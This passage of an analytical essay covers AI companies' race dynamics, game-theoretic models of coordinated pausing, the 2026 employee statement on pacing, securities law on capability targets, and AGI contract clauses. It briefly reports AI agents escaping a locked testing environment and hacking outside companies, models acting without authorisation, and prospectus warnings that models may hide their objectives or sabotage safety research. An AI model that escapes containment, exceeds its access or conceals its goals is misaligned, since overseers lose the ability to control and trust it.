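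*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that racing is the best choice whatever a rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing isn't in a company's or country's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race as well. If so, a company deciding whether to announce an ambitious date should count the extra competition as a disadvantage of announcing.

### Getting both companies to stop

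Some executives say they would slow down if everyone else did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and examines why coordination is hard.

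In one model, two companies improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a company that stops can't start again. While either company continues, a disaster could destroy both businesses. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning money from what they have built.

If each company sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that they are both rational, neither goes past the point where it would stop if its rival's technology stayed at the current level. A company that stops there knows the other will see this and stop too.

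Fudenberg and Koh then add two problems. A company notices only after a delay that its rival has stopped, and it suspects the rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. In this model, trust is the probability that the rival is rational.

With the paper's illustrative values and time measured in years, a disaster occurs after an average of one year of racing. Each company's future is worth 10 times its current annual profit if both stop now, but only about 1.2 times if both race forever. If one company stops and its rival never does, the future of the company that stops is worth about 0.7 times its current annual profit, because it faces the same danger and also falls behind.

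Suppose that it takes three years on average to notice that a rival has stopped, and that the two companies plan to stop today. One of them could secretly carry on until it was sure that the other had stopped. Against a rational rival, this would be a mistake, because it would get 4.6 instead of 10. Against a rival that never stops, it would get 1.2 instead of 0.7. Stopping as planned is the better choice if the company trusts its rival at least 7.5%. This gives three cases:

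- **Low trust, below 7.5%.** Both companies race until there is a disaster.
- **Intermediate trust, from 7.5% to 24%.** Both companies may stop at once, but they may also race forever, because neither wants to stop first. Each outcome is stable if both expect it.
- **High trust, above 24%.** Stopping first is now worthwhile even if the rival would otherwise carry on, because it will probably stop when it notices. Two rational companies could still end up racing forever, but this quickly becomes less likely as trust rises. At 50% trust, the probability is at most about 10%.

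The percentages are low because racing is so disastrous with these values, so nobody should use them to estimate how much OpenAI and Anthropic need to trust each other. What matters is how they change when companies can notice a stop sooner:

| Average delay in noticing a stop | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | What happens at 8% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 7.5% | 24% | Both may stop together, or both may race |
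| 1 year | 12% | 11% | Both race |
| 6 months | 18% | 7.9% | One may stop first and the other follow |

Reducing the delay from three years to one can make things worse, because a company then gets more from carrying on until it sees its rival stop (6.9 instead of 4.6). It therefore needs more trust before it will stop at the agreed time, and at 8% trust the plan to stop together fails.

With a six-month delay, a company that stops first doesn't wait long for a rational rival to follow, and 8% trust is just enough to make stopping first worthwhile. An early stop is possible again, but now one company leads and the other follows. An early stop isn't very reliable at 8% trust, since the paper's upper limit on the chance that two rational companies race forever is about 97%, compared with about 12% at 20% trust.

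Trust seems to matter more than speed. If the companies were certain that they were both rational, racing forever would be stable only with an average delay of more than 15 years. Clark concludes from the paper that companies need to share information about their AI development and have ways to verify it, as countries have done with nuclear weapons. I mostly agree, but given the middle row of the table, I wouldn't assume that every small improvement in verification will help.

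### A target doesn't show what a company is doing

Neither *Racing to the Precipice* nor *Racing to Ruin* is directly about capability targets. In the first, teams may know how capable their rivals are, and in the second, they eventually see that a rival has stopped. A target is only a stated intention. In October 2025, OpenAI's rivals couldn't check whether it was organising its research around the intern, or infer from the target date what OpenAI would do if they slowed down.

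A target could still affect trust, because a company that keeps announcing ambitious dates may look like one that will never stop, particularly if it doesn't say when it would. OpenAI has the stopping rule in its *Preparedness Framework*, but Pachocki didn't mention it when he gave the dates. Competitors would have learned more about whether OpenAI was willing to stop if he had presented the two together.

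*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer to how AI companies work because its model lets them slow down, pause and resume. In the model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and there is no danger as long as the most advanced company doesn't get ahead of it. Keeping to this speed is called pacing. The paper also covers the case where a company can hide its latest systems until it deploys them.

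Suppose that safety research advances at half the speed at which a company could develop AI, and that internal systems stay hidden for six months. If a company promises to develop AI no faster than safety research advances but secretly races, it will be three months of full-speed progress ahead when its rival finds out. The rival can then race too, but it will still be three months behind. A longer delay would allow a larger lead, which makes cheating more tempting.

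The effect of this delay depends on the danger. If the danger is low enough, the companies can't sustain pacing, however short the delay is. If it is high enough, they can sustain pacing however long the delay is. At intermediate levels of danger, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough. Racing is still possible in every case, so more openness can make pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

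Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by letting METR follow their research from inside. This is very different from announcing a date. If OpenAI had kept its plans for 2028 private but let an outside evaluator report every month on how much research its agents could do, rivals would have had a better idea of whether they needed to worry, though they would have known less about its ambitions. The reports might also have shown them that the race was close, which is when Armstrong's teams cut corners. I don't know which effect would be larger. It probably depends on whether the companies already have an agreement that the information would help them enforce.

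### Anthropic's June 2026 post

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published a post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about how much of its own AI development it had automated. They warned that recursive self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", though it hadn't happened yet. The post was mainly a progress report, and Anthropic didn't name a target date for having an automated researcher.

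According to Nolan, Anthropic also supported a pause, but only if several well-resourced companies at or near the frontier in more than one country agreed to stop "under the same conditions". Nolan's headline that Anthropic "urges a global pause" omits this condition. In the terms of *Racing to Ruin*, Anthropic offered to stop together with its rivals but not to stop first.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its central commitment never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors continued. The new policy commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts. This is the clearest case of competitors affecting a frontier developer's decisions, because the company itself gave them as a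 reason. But Kaplan was talking about competitors training models, and Nolan doesn't report that he mentioned anyone's target.

Some observers suspected another motive for the June post. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a share sale the week before, and its $965 billion valuation had recently overtaken OpenAI's. A warning that its AI might soon build itself could make the company look responsible and extremely valuable. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of using safety to get regulations that would slow its rivals, which the company denies.

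The post's effect on rivals is just as hard to determine. An executive at another company might read the offer to pause and think a deal was possible, or read how much faster Anthropic's engineers were producing code and decide to hurry. The offer would have been more informative if Anthropic had said which companies it meant, how long they should pause, and what evidence it would accept that they had paused.

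### The July 2026 statement on buying time

On 28 July, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people can understand or control. Industry, government and society may therefore need "the option to buy time". But each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for a coordinated slowdown don't yet exist. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

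The open letter from frontier lab employees doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this was why so many people could sign it, since they didn't have to agree on whether a slowdown was necessary yet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, considered the letter too soft. He objected to phrases like "may need" and to the suggestion that security measures and oversight could be enough to deal with self-improving AI. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague.

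The list had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy that a GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved that evening shows that 267 of the signers were anonymous. By September the list had 1,386 signatures.

Several people who appear earlier in this story signed it, including Pachocki and Achiam from OpenAI, and Amodei, Kaplan, Clark, Cherny and Leike from Anthropic. So did John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory. Mowshowitz quotes a count from that week, which used LinkedIn to estimate how many people each company employed:

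| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These are small minorities, though many employees don't work on frontier models and the signatories included some of the most senior researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz doesn't list Altman among the prominent OpenAI signatories, but writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that Altman told reporters the petition was "very important" and that OpenAI had taken part in its "language".

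Schulman said he signed because the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. For a belief to be common knowledge, people must also know that others share it. Suppose researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic privately want a way to slow down, but each group thinks the other wants to race, so neither proposes anything. Once they have all signed the same public statement, each group knows what the other wants, and knows that the other group knows the same about them. This could raise trust in the sense used in *Racing to Ruin*, although an employee's signature doesn't bind the company.

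Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed, mentioned antitrust problems, which even companies that trusted each other would face. Competition law generally restricts what rivals can agree among themselves, which is one reason to ask a government for help instead of arranging everything privately.

### Did one company's target change another's plans?

There is no good public evidence that OpenAI's livestreamed announcement of a date for automating AI research affected rival developers. The closest evidence may be the July statement's remark, nine months later, about what the leading companies believe. But the signatories worked at these companies and could see for themselves how much research AI was doing, so they would probably have known that automation was close even without the announcement.

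The companies gave other reasons for their actions. Anthropic cited its own research on recursive self-improvement, published the month before, when it endorsed the statement. OpenAI had revealed on 21 July that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman gave this as the reason for OpenAI's pause in training that month. The accident at his own company seems to have affected him more than any rival's announcement. He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

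By September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation. Fortune (2026) reports that this was partly a response to the July statement, but that both companies were also said to be working on more powerful models. The statement may have had some effect on the companies, but because it was a joint request from their own employees, it is poor evidence of how a company responds when a competitor announces a date.

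Support for slowing down grew in the same month that OpenAI declared its intern target met. Amodei called for pacing frontier development, and Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This support could have grown without the target, because OpenAI had also just released GPT-6 Astra, the July incidents were still recent, and more than a thousand employees had already asked for a way to slow down.

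The lack of evidence doesn't show that targets have no effect on rivals. If Anthropic or Google had moved up an internal deadline after OpenAI's livestream, it would have had little reason to tell anyone. The most useful evidence would be rivals' plans and budgets from just before and just after 28 October 2025. It would be fairly convincing if a company had brought forward its own date for an automated researcher in November and its managers had written that OpenAI's date was the reason. Buying more computing power would be weaker evidence, because the company might have done so anyway.

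## What investors and securities law make of capability targets

Investors' reactions to a capability target should be easier to see than rivals' reactions, because investors put a price on a company whenever they buy its shares, while rivals rarely explain why they change their plans. Reactions to OpenAI's targets are still hard to isolate, because the company announced them alongside much bigger financial news and has no publicly traded shares.

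### Targets announced beside financial news

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that let it give investors ordinary shares, without the profit limits of its old structure. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had made $22.5 billion of its investment conditional on this change. On the livestream that day, Altman also said going public was the company's most likely path, given how much capital it would need.

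Investors were clearly part of the audience, but the evidence that OpenAI chose the target dates to please them is much weaker. SoftBank's money depended on the restructuring, not on OpenAI building an AI research intern. OpenAI also didn't fully control the day of the announcement, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware had to accept the restructuring first. Pachocki presented the dates as goals the company already used internally.

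In June 2026, OpenAI reportedly published *Built for broad benefit* on the day it disclosed that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a share sale. The document's wording about automated research was weaker than OpenAI's wording in October, though a company trying to excite investors would more naturally have made it stronger. Lawyers preparing a share sale often weaken such statements, but OpenAI hasn't said that this happened.

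Anthropic's timing was similar. It submitted its own draft on 1 June and published its post on recursive self-improvement three days later, which the Miami Herald said complicated "a clean reading" of the warning. But Anthropic had discussed the subject before. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in early May, Jack Clark said there was a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

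A company's motive for announcing a target would look more financial if it had said nothing about automated research until it needed money. Anthropic doesn't fit that description. OpenAI fits it a little better, because it gave its first official timeline on the day of its restructuring.

### Whether a target raised anyone's valuation

Economists usually measure the effect of news on a share price with an event study. They estimate how much the price would have moved that day given the rest of the market, then attribute the difference between that estimate and the actual move to the news. The method works only if nothing else important happened to the company at the same time.

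OpenAI had no public share price in October 2025. The closest substitute was Microsoft's, since Microsoft owned about 27% of the restructured company. Microsoft's shares rose about 2% on 28 October, but investors also learned that day how large Microsoft's stake was, how long it would keep its rights to OpenAI's technology, and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

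Even on a quiet day, the effect on Microsoft's share price might be too small to detect. Suppose OpenAI would be worth $2 trillion if it built an automated researcher on time and $400 billion otherwise (both numbers are invented). Each extra percentage point of probability would then add $16 billion to OpenAI's value. That is about 3% of the $500 billion valuation at which its employees had sold shares earlier that month, so the company would have a strong reason to sound confident. But Microsoft's stake would gain only $4.3 billion, or about 0.1% of Microsoft's own value of roughly $4 trillion, and its shares move by more than that on most days.

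Anthropic's share sale doesn't settle the matter either. Two days before trading began, Anthropic estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The shares closed their first day, 19 November, at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). That implies an offer price of about $83, above the estimated range, so demand had probably been stronger than the banks expected. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026).

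The 17% rise was ordinary for a first day of trading, although it looks impressive because US share indexes hit seven-month lows at the same time. Newly listed American shares have risen by almost a fifth on their first day on average since 1980, according to data collected by the economist Jay Ritter. Anthropic had also declared that it met its research-acceleration threshold nine days earlier, when it had no public share price for the news to affect.

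Analysts' opinions are no easier to break down. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that the investment bank Needham recommended buying the shares and set a price target of $150. That is about 80% above the offer price, and it could reflect sales growth, expected automation, or both. In *Anthropic*, a June note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) had given the verdict "Quality confirmed. Price pending" and asked what the prospectus would have to show to justify the company's earlier $965 billion valuation.

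No public evidence shows that a capability target raised a company's valuation. Investors may still care a lot about automated research. Isolating a target's effect would require a listed company to announce one unexpectedly on a day without other news.

### The $1.4 trillion beside the target

Investors asked more questions about OpenAI's planned spending on computing than about its goal of building an AI research intern. A few days after the livestream, Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter had invested in OpenAI, asked on a podcast how a company with a reported $13 billion in revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion.

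Altman said that revenue was well above that figure and offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares. He also said that OpenAI was betting that ChatGPT would keep growing, that it could succeed in cloud computing and consumer devices, and that AI able to automate science would "create huge value". The last bet connects the research programme to the spending more directly than any share price does. If investors doubted that AI would automate much research, they would reject one of Altman's reasons for building the data centres.

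On 6 November, Altman wrote that the $1.4 trillion in commitments covered about eight years, and that OpenAI expected to end 2025 with annualised revenue above $20 billion. The commitments equalled 70 years of revenue at that rate, so the plan required enormous revenue growth. Later that month, HSBC analysts estimated that OpenAI would be $207 billion short of the money it needed by 2030.

Part of the total was also less firm than the word "commitments" suggests. The chipmaker Nvidia had signed only a letter of intent for its 10-gigawatt deal with OpenAI, and it warned shareholders that the two companies might never reach a final agreement. As a listed company, Nvidia had to be more careful in its filings than Altman was on a livestream.

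In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was now telling investors to expect about $600 billion of computing spending by 2030. The earlier figure of $1.4 trillion covered eight years, so the two can't be compared directly. If OpenAI spent the $1.4 trillion evenly, it would spend $875 billion in the first five years, and $600 billion would be a cut of almost a third. If its spending grew by 30% a year instead, the first five years would come to only about $530 billion, and $600 billion would not be a cut. OpenAI didn't publish the yearly figures needed to tell whether it had cut its plans.

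Pachocki repeated both research targets the following month. Either OpenAI thought it could meet them with less computing power, or the reduction affected years and uses that the targets didn't depend on. An investor who had accepted the spending because of the targets would want to know which explanation was correct.

Anthropic gave a comparable total under stricter conditions. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company's filing lists about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. The filing also shows that Anthropic lost $567 million on its operations that quarter, partly because it had spent $5 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts.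 A company that expects to need a lot of computing power saves money by signing early, but it still has to pay if the expected progress doesn't arrive.

### When a missed target can lead to a lawsuit

Missing a target isn't illegal. Under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, investors must show that someone knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that they relied on it when buying or selling and lost money because of it. The rule also covers private companies. OpenAI's investors and employees trade its shares, so Altman's remarks on a livestream could in principle lead to a case.

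A hedged target gives investors little to sue over. Missing the deadline would not make "We aim to have an intern by September" false, as long as OpenAI had that aim when it said so.

Congress added more protection in 1995 because it feared that lawsuits were discouraging companies from discussing their plans. A company has two main ways to defeat a private lawsuit over a forward-looking statement, which is a statement about future plans or results. It can show that it labelled the statement as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. It can also win if the investors fail to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

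This protection has large gaps. It covers only companies that already file regular reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and OpenAI was not one in October 2025. It doesn't stop the SEC from bringing its own cases. Congress also excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, when investors know least about the company.

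The rules for an IPO are also stricter because Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy the shares sue over an important false statement in the registration statement, the document that includes the prospectus, without showing that the company intended to deceive anyone. If Anthropic's registration statement contained such a false statement, and someone who bought 100 shares at $83 sold them at $60, the buyer could claim $2,300, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic proved had another cause.

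| Where a company states a target | Must investors prove knowledge or recklessness? | Does the 1995 protection apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Private company's livestream | Yes | No |
| IPO registration statement | No | No |
| Listed company's earnings call | Yes, and actual knowledge if the statement is forward-looking | Yes |

The table suggests that companies should say the least about future capabilities in an IPO filing and can say more afterwards. Amodei now has more legal protection when he gives a date for an automated researcher on an earnings call than he had as head of a private company, but he also has far more shareholders who might sue.

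Warnings still help in an IPO, because judges had developed a similar defence before Congress acted. In a 1993 case, bondholders sued over the prospectus for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino, in which its backers said they believed the casino would earn enough to repay its debt. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because the prospectus also gave detailed reasons why it might not, including the casino's lack of an operating history.

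The warnings have to be specific, though. "We may totally fail" gives no reason why OpenAI might fail. A warning to investors about the March 2028 target would be much stronger if it included how often OpenAI's agents still needed human help with tasks of a day or less.

Companies can also present a forecast as an opinion. The US Supreme Court considered this in *Omnicare* (2015), a Section 11 case about a pharmacy company that had written that it believed its contracts were legal. Justice Elena Kagan explained that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But a company can still be liable in three situations:

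- It doesn't hold the opinion.
- The opinion contains a false fact. "We believe our intern, which works alone for three days, will lead to an automated researcher" is partly a claim about what the intern can already do.
- It leaves out facts about the basis for the opinion, and this makes the opinion misleading. Kagan's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

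Suppose an AI company wrote in an IPO filing, "We believe we will have an automated researcher by March 2028." The company would be in legal trouble if its own research managers had estimated a 10% chance, but probably not if they had estimated 70% and the project failed. But an investor would have to find out about the estimate, and the Court said that an opinion isn't misleading merely because the company knew some facts against it.

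### Tesla's self-driving dates

Tesla's promises about self-driving cars show how these rules work in practice. In October 2016, the company said all the cars it was producing had the hardware for full self-driving. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019, he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither prediction came true on time.

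Tesla shareholders sued the company and Elon Musk in February 2023, arguing that they had misled investors about when Tesla's self-driving technology would arrive and how safe it was. Araceli Martínez-Olguín, a federal judge in California, dismissed the complaint in September 2024. She treated the predictions about timing as forward-looking, and found that the shareholders hadn't adequately shown that the other statements were false or that Musk had known they were false.

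An earlier case over Tesla's factory goals shows why it is so hard to sue over missed target dates. In 2017, Tesla aimed to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, and Musk said it was on track. Shareholders alleged that employees had told him the goal was impossible. Tesla built fewer than 2,500 Model 3s in the whole final quarter and reached the weekly goal about six months late. But in *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled for the company. The court reasoned that announcing a goal implies the speaker thinks it achievable, so saying the company is "on track" mostly repeats the goal. Musk's private beliefs didn't matter because Tesla had given adequate warnings.

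The result would probably have been different if Tesla had falsely said that it already had a finished production line, since this is a claim about the present. Such claims have caused Tesla more trouble with its customers. In August 2025, another California judge, Rita Lin, let a large group of buyers sue together under consumer law, partly over the claim that their cars already had the necessary hardware. That January, Musk had told investors that Tesla would have to replace the computers in older cars whose owners had paid for full self-driving.

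By this logic, OpenAI took a greater legal risk in September 2026, when it claimed to have an "intern", than in October 2025, when it only stated a goal of having one. It reduced the risk by writing "according to our measurements" and using a definition that is easy to meet. But if those measurements were wrong, OpenAI couldn't defend them as predictions.

Securities law creates a rather perverse incentive because it gives a company more protection for an optimistic target date than for an optimistic progress report, although outsiders can learn much more from the report.

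### Publicity before a share sale

A company planning an IPO also has to be careful about what it says outside its filing. US law forbids offering shares to the public before filing a registration statement, and the SEC defines an offer broadly, so publicity that raises interest in the company can count as one. If a company breaks this rule, the SEC can delay the sale, and buyers may be able to demand their money back.

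Anthropic's notice of 1 June 2026 shows what a company can safely announce at this stage. It stated that Anthropic had submitted a draft, that the number and price of the shares were undecided, and that the notice was "not an offer to sell securities". Anthropic issued it under Rule 135, which allows a few basic facts about a planned sale and very little else.

Two other rules are more relevant to a capability target. The first generally protects communications made more than 30 days before the public filing if they don't mention the sale and the company takes reasonable steps to stop them spreading later. Anthropic published its self-improvement post 144 days before its public filing, which meets the timing condition. The second rule lets a private company keep releasing the ordinary factual information it gives its customers. It doesn't cover forecasts, so it would more easily protect a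 statement that a model scored 80% on a test than a target date for building an automated researcher.

Google had this problem in 2004, when *Playboy* published an interview with its founders shortly before its IPO. Google added the interview to its prospectus, which made it legally responsible for what the founders had said. If Altman gave a similar interview about OpenAI's 2028 target just before the company sold shares, its lawyers might have to consider doing the same.

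OpenAI may have some time before this becomes urgent, since Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects its share sale next year. But if a target date OpenAI gave in October 2025 has disappeared by 2027, the company may have lost confidence in it, or its lawyers may have advised removing it before the sale.

### What Anthropic told investors about automated research

Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. It is the first long account of automated AI research that a frontier developer has given under Section 11. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks. According to the Chinese business news report *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (虎嗅网, 2026), six of the nine safety warnings are about AI itself, including recursive self-improvement.

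Some of these warnings are very unusual for a prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into future models. Some models have become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

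Automating research is also central to Anthropic's business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the company's core plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The company therefore warns of a commercial risk if it fails to automate its research and a safety risk if it succeeds. Investors can tell from these warnings that automation is very important, but not how likely it is.

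Nolan thought these were perhaps the "wildest" risk disclosures ever made by a company going public, while Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was downplaying the danger "quite a lot". Nolan was probably comparing the filing with those of other companies, which hardly ever warn investors about human extinction. Mowshowitz was probably comparing it with statements like Amodei's public estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, which makes a brief mention of existential risk seem mild.

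Anthropic's public statements about timing were also more precise than its filing. Clark's forecast included a probability and a year. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which future models it expects to accelerate its research, by how much, or when. The lack of protection for IPO forecasts is a likely explanation, though companies often leave long-range predictions out of a prospectus for other reasons. Clark was also giving a personal opinion about the field, which Anthropic may not share.

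Lawyers have good reason to include every risk they can think of, because a specific warning may later protect the company. A warning in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence of what a company believes. Changes to a warning are more informative, because somebody must have had a reason to make them. Anthropic revised its paragraph about self-improvement twice in about two weeks:

| Filing | Noticing an acceleration in its research | Its research-acceleration threshold |
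|---|---|---|
| 26 October | "May not identify" one until afterwards | No warning that it was close |
| 2 November | Had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards | "May imminently meet" it; no current model exceeds it |
| 10 November | Same as 2 November | Has met it, judging by expected models and overall progress |

The wording in the middle column changed from saying that something could happen to admitting that it had. This distinction matters legally because a company can mislead investors by presenting a past event as a mere possibility. In 2023, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook over a warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data, because the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. Anthropic didn't explain its revision, so it may have been following its lawyers' advice, answering questions from the SEC or simply correcting the record.

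Zinner found no separate announcement of the 10 November declaration in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. OpenAI had published a long post about its intern two months earlier. Anthropic's declaration could be more important, but the company disclosed it in an amended risk factor, mainly as a warning. This fits the different incentives for targets and thresholds, although Anthropic had said in its newest model's documentation that it would soon publish more about acceleration.

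According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic also wrote in the November filings that it doesn't intend to let Claude design and improve frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if this becomes technically possible. It was considering a change to its safety policy to keep people in charge. "We do not intend" is weaker than a promise, which is what IT之家 called it. If Anthropic changed its mind in 2028, investors would have to show that it had been insincere in 2026.

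Shareholders who think Anthropic is automating research too slowly or too quickly would also have little recourse except to sell their shares. The founders' special share gives them 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic chooses a majority of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' profits against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

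### Contracts that depend on AGI

A contract can also tie payments to a capability, which gives the capability financial effects without any lawsuit. In an odd variation on this, OpenAI gave its early investors an unusually specific warning. It told them to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

Under the October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, if an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments would end and Microsoft would lose its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through its cloud. Microsoft would keep its rights to the models and products until 2032, even after AGI, so it stood to lose less than under the original contract.

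Press reports put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20%. If OpenAI had $30 billion of revenue in a year (an invented figure), it would owe Microsoft $6 billion. Declaring AGI one year earlier would then save OpenAI $6 billion, while Microsoft would want the declaration as late as possible. Neither company could be trusted to decide alone whether AGI had been reached, which is a good reason for a panel. But the companies didn't publish the test the panel would use or explain how they would choose its members, and a panel can't do much with a definition that nobody agrees on.

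An automated AI researcher wouldn't necessarily have counted as AGI, because OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms of most economically valuable work, and AI research is only one kind. But if OpenAI had met its March 2028 target and persuaded the panel that the system was AGI, Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's confidential research methods almost three years before that access was due to end in 2030.

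The April 2026 change to the agreement removed most of this incentive, because OpenAI's payments would now continue through 2030, up to a total cap. When Brockman later suggested that Astra was AGI, his remark no longer threatened Microsoft's income.

OpenAI's AGI target may have mattered to Amazon. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and The Information reported that $35 billion of this could depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI. Going public would be much easier to verify than achieving AGI.

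## How AI researchers and forecasters have responded

AI researchers and forecasters have argued about whether OpenAI deserves credit for announcing its plans, whether an automated AI researcher would lead to self-improving AI, and whether anyone should try to build one. Most were discussing recursive self-improvement in general, so their remarks apply only indirectly to OpenAI's two target dates.

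### Credit for sharing the plan

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, often says of such announcements that at least the company is sharing its plans. This praise is limited but fair, because people can't prepare for a plan or object to it unless they know it exists.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers OpenAI had just fired, praised its openness more warmly in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from October 2026. They wrote that staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the week the three were fired. They were especially proud of OpenAI's work with outside auditors that summer, including the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, because it had "helped alert the world to the realities of the AI frontier". However, they were praising detailed cooperation with outsiders, which reveals far more than a target date does.

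### Doubts about self-improving AI

In the German magazine Der Spiegel's article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, Schlak (2026) reported that in July 2026 no AI could make a complete, improved copy of itself. Some could improve small parts of their own software, such as the code that determines how fast a model trains.

Zitong Yang, who had defended a Stanford doctorate on self-improving AI in March and was about to start work at OpenAI, told Schlak that self-improvement still depended on people to decide which part of the code to improve. A truly self-improving system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the smaller tasks itself. AI was also not good enough at judging its own results, which Yang considered "the real gap".

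Suppose an AI proposes 100 changes to its training code, of which 10 are improvements (all numbers are invented). If its own checks pass 9 of the 10 good changes but also 18 of the 90 bad ones, two-thirds of the changes it adopts are bad, and the next version may be worse than the last. If the checks pass the same 9 good changes but only 2 bad ones, 9 of the 11 adopted changes are good. The AI proposes the same changes either way, but it is likely to improve only with the stricter checks.

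OpenAI could meet its March 2028 target without solving either of Yang's problems. In its September 2026 description, the automated researcher works under human supervision, so people could still choose the goals and check the results. Kahn took the target to mean a system that could set its own research questions, which would be a much bigger step towards self-improvement.

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, is more optimistic than Yang. He told Schlak that solutions exist for all the obstacles to RSI and only need refining. But he gave self-improving AI a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance within five. The two years end in July 2028, so he apparently thinks OpenAI's target date is at least 90% likely to pass without self-improving AI. Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that has raised more than $650 million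 to build such a system. This gives him a financial reason to sound confident, which makes his 10% estimate more believable.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on RSI for more than three decades, also expects AI to overcome the present barriers. But he thinks the real leap will come when robots can operate machines and tools well enough to build more robots. On that view, an automated researcher that works only on software would be an early stage.

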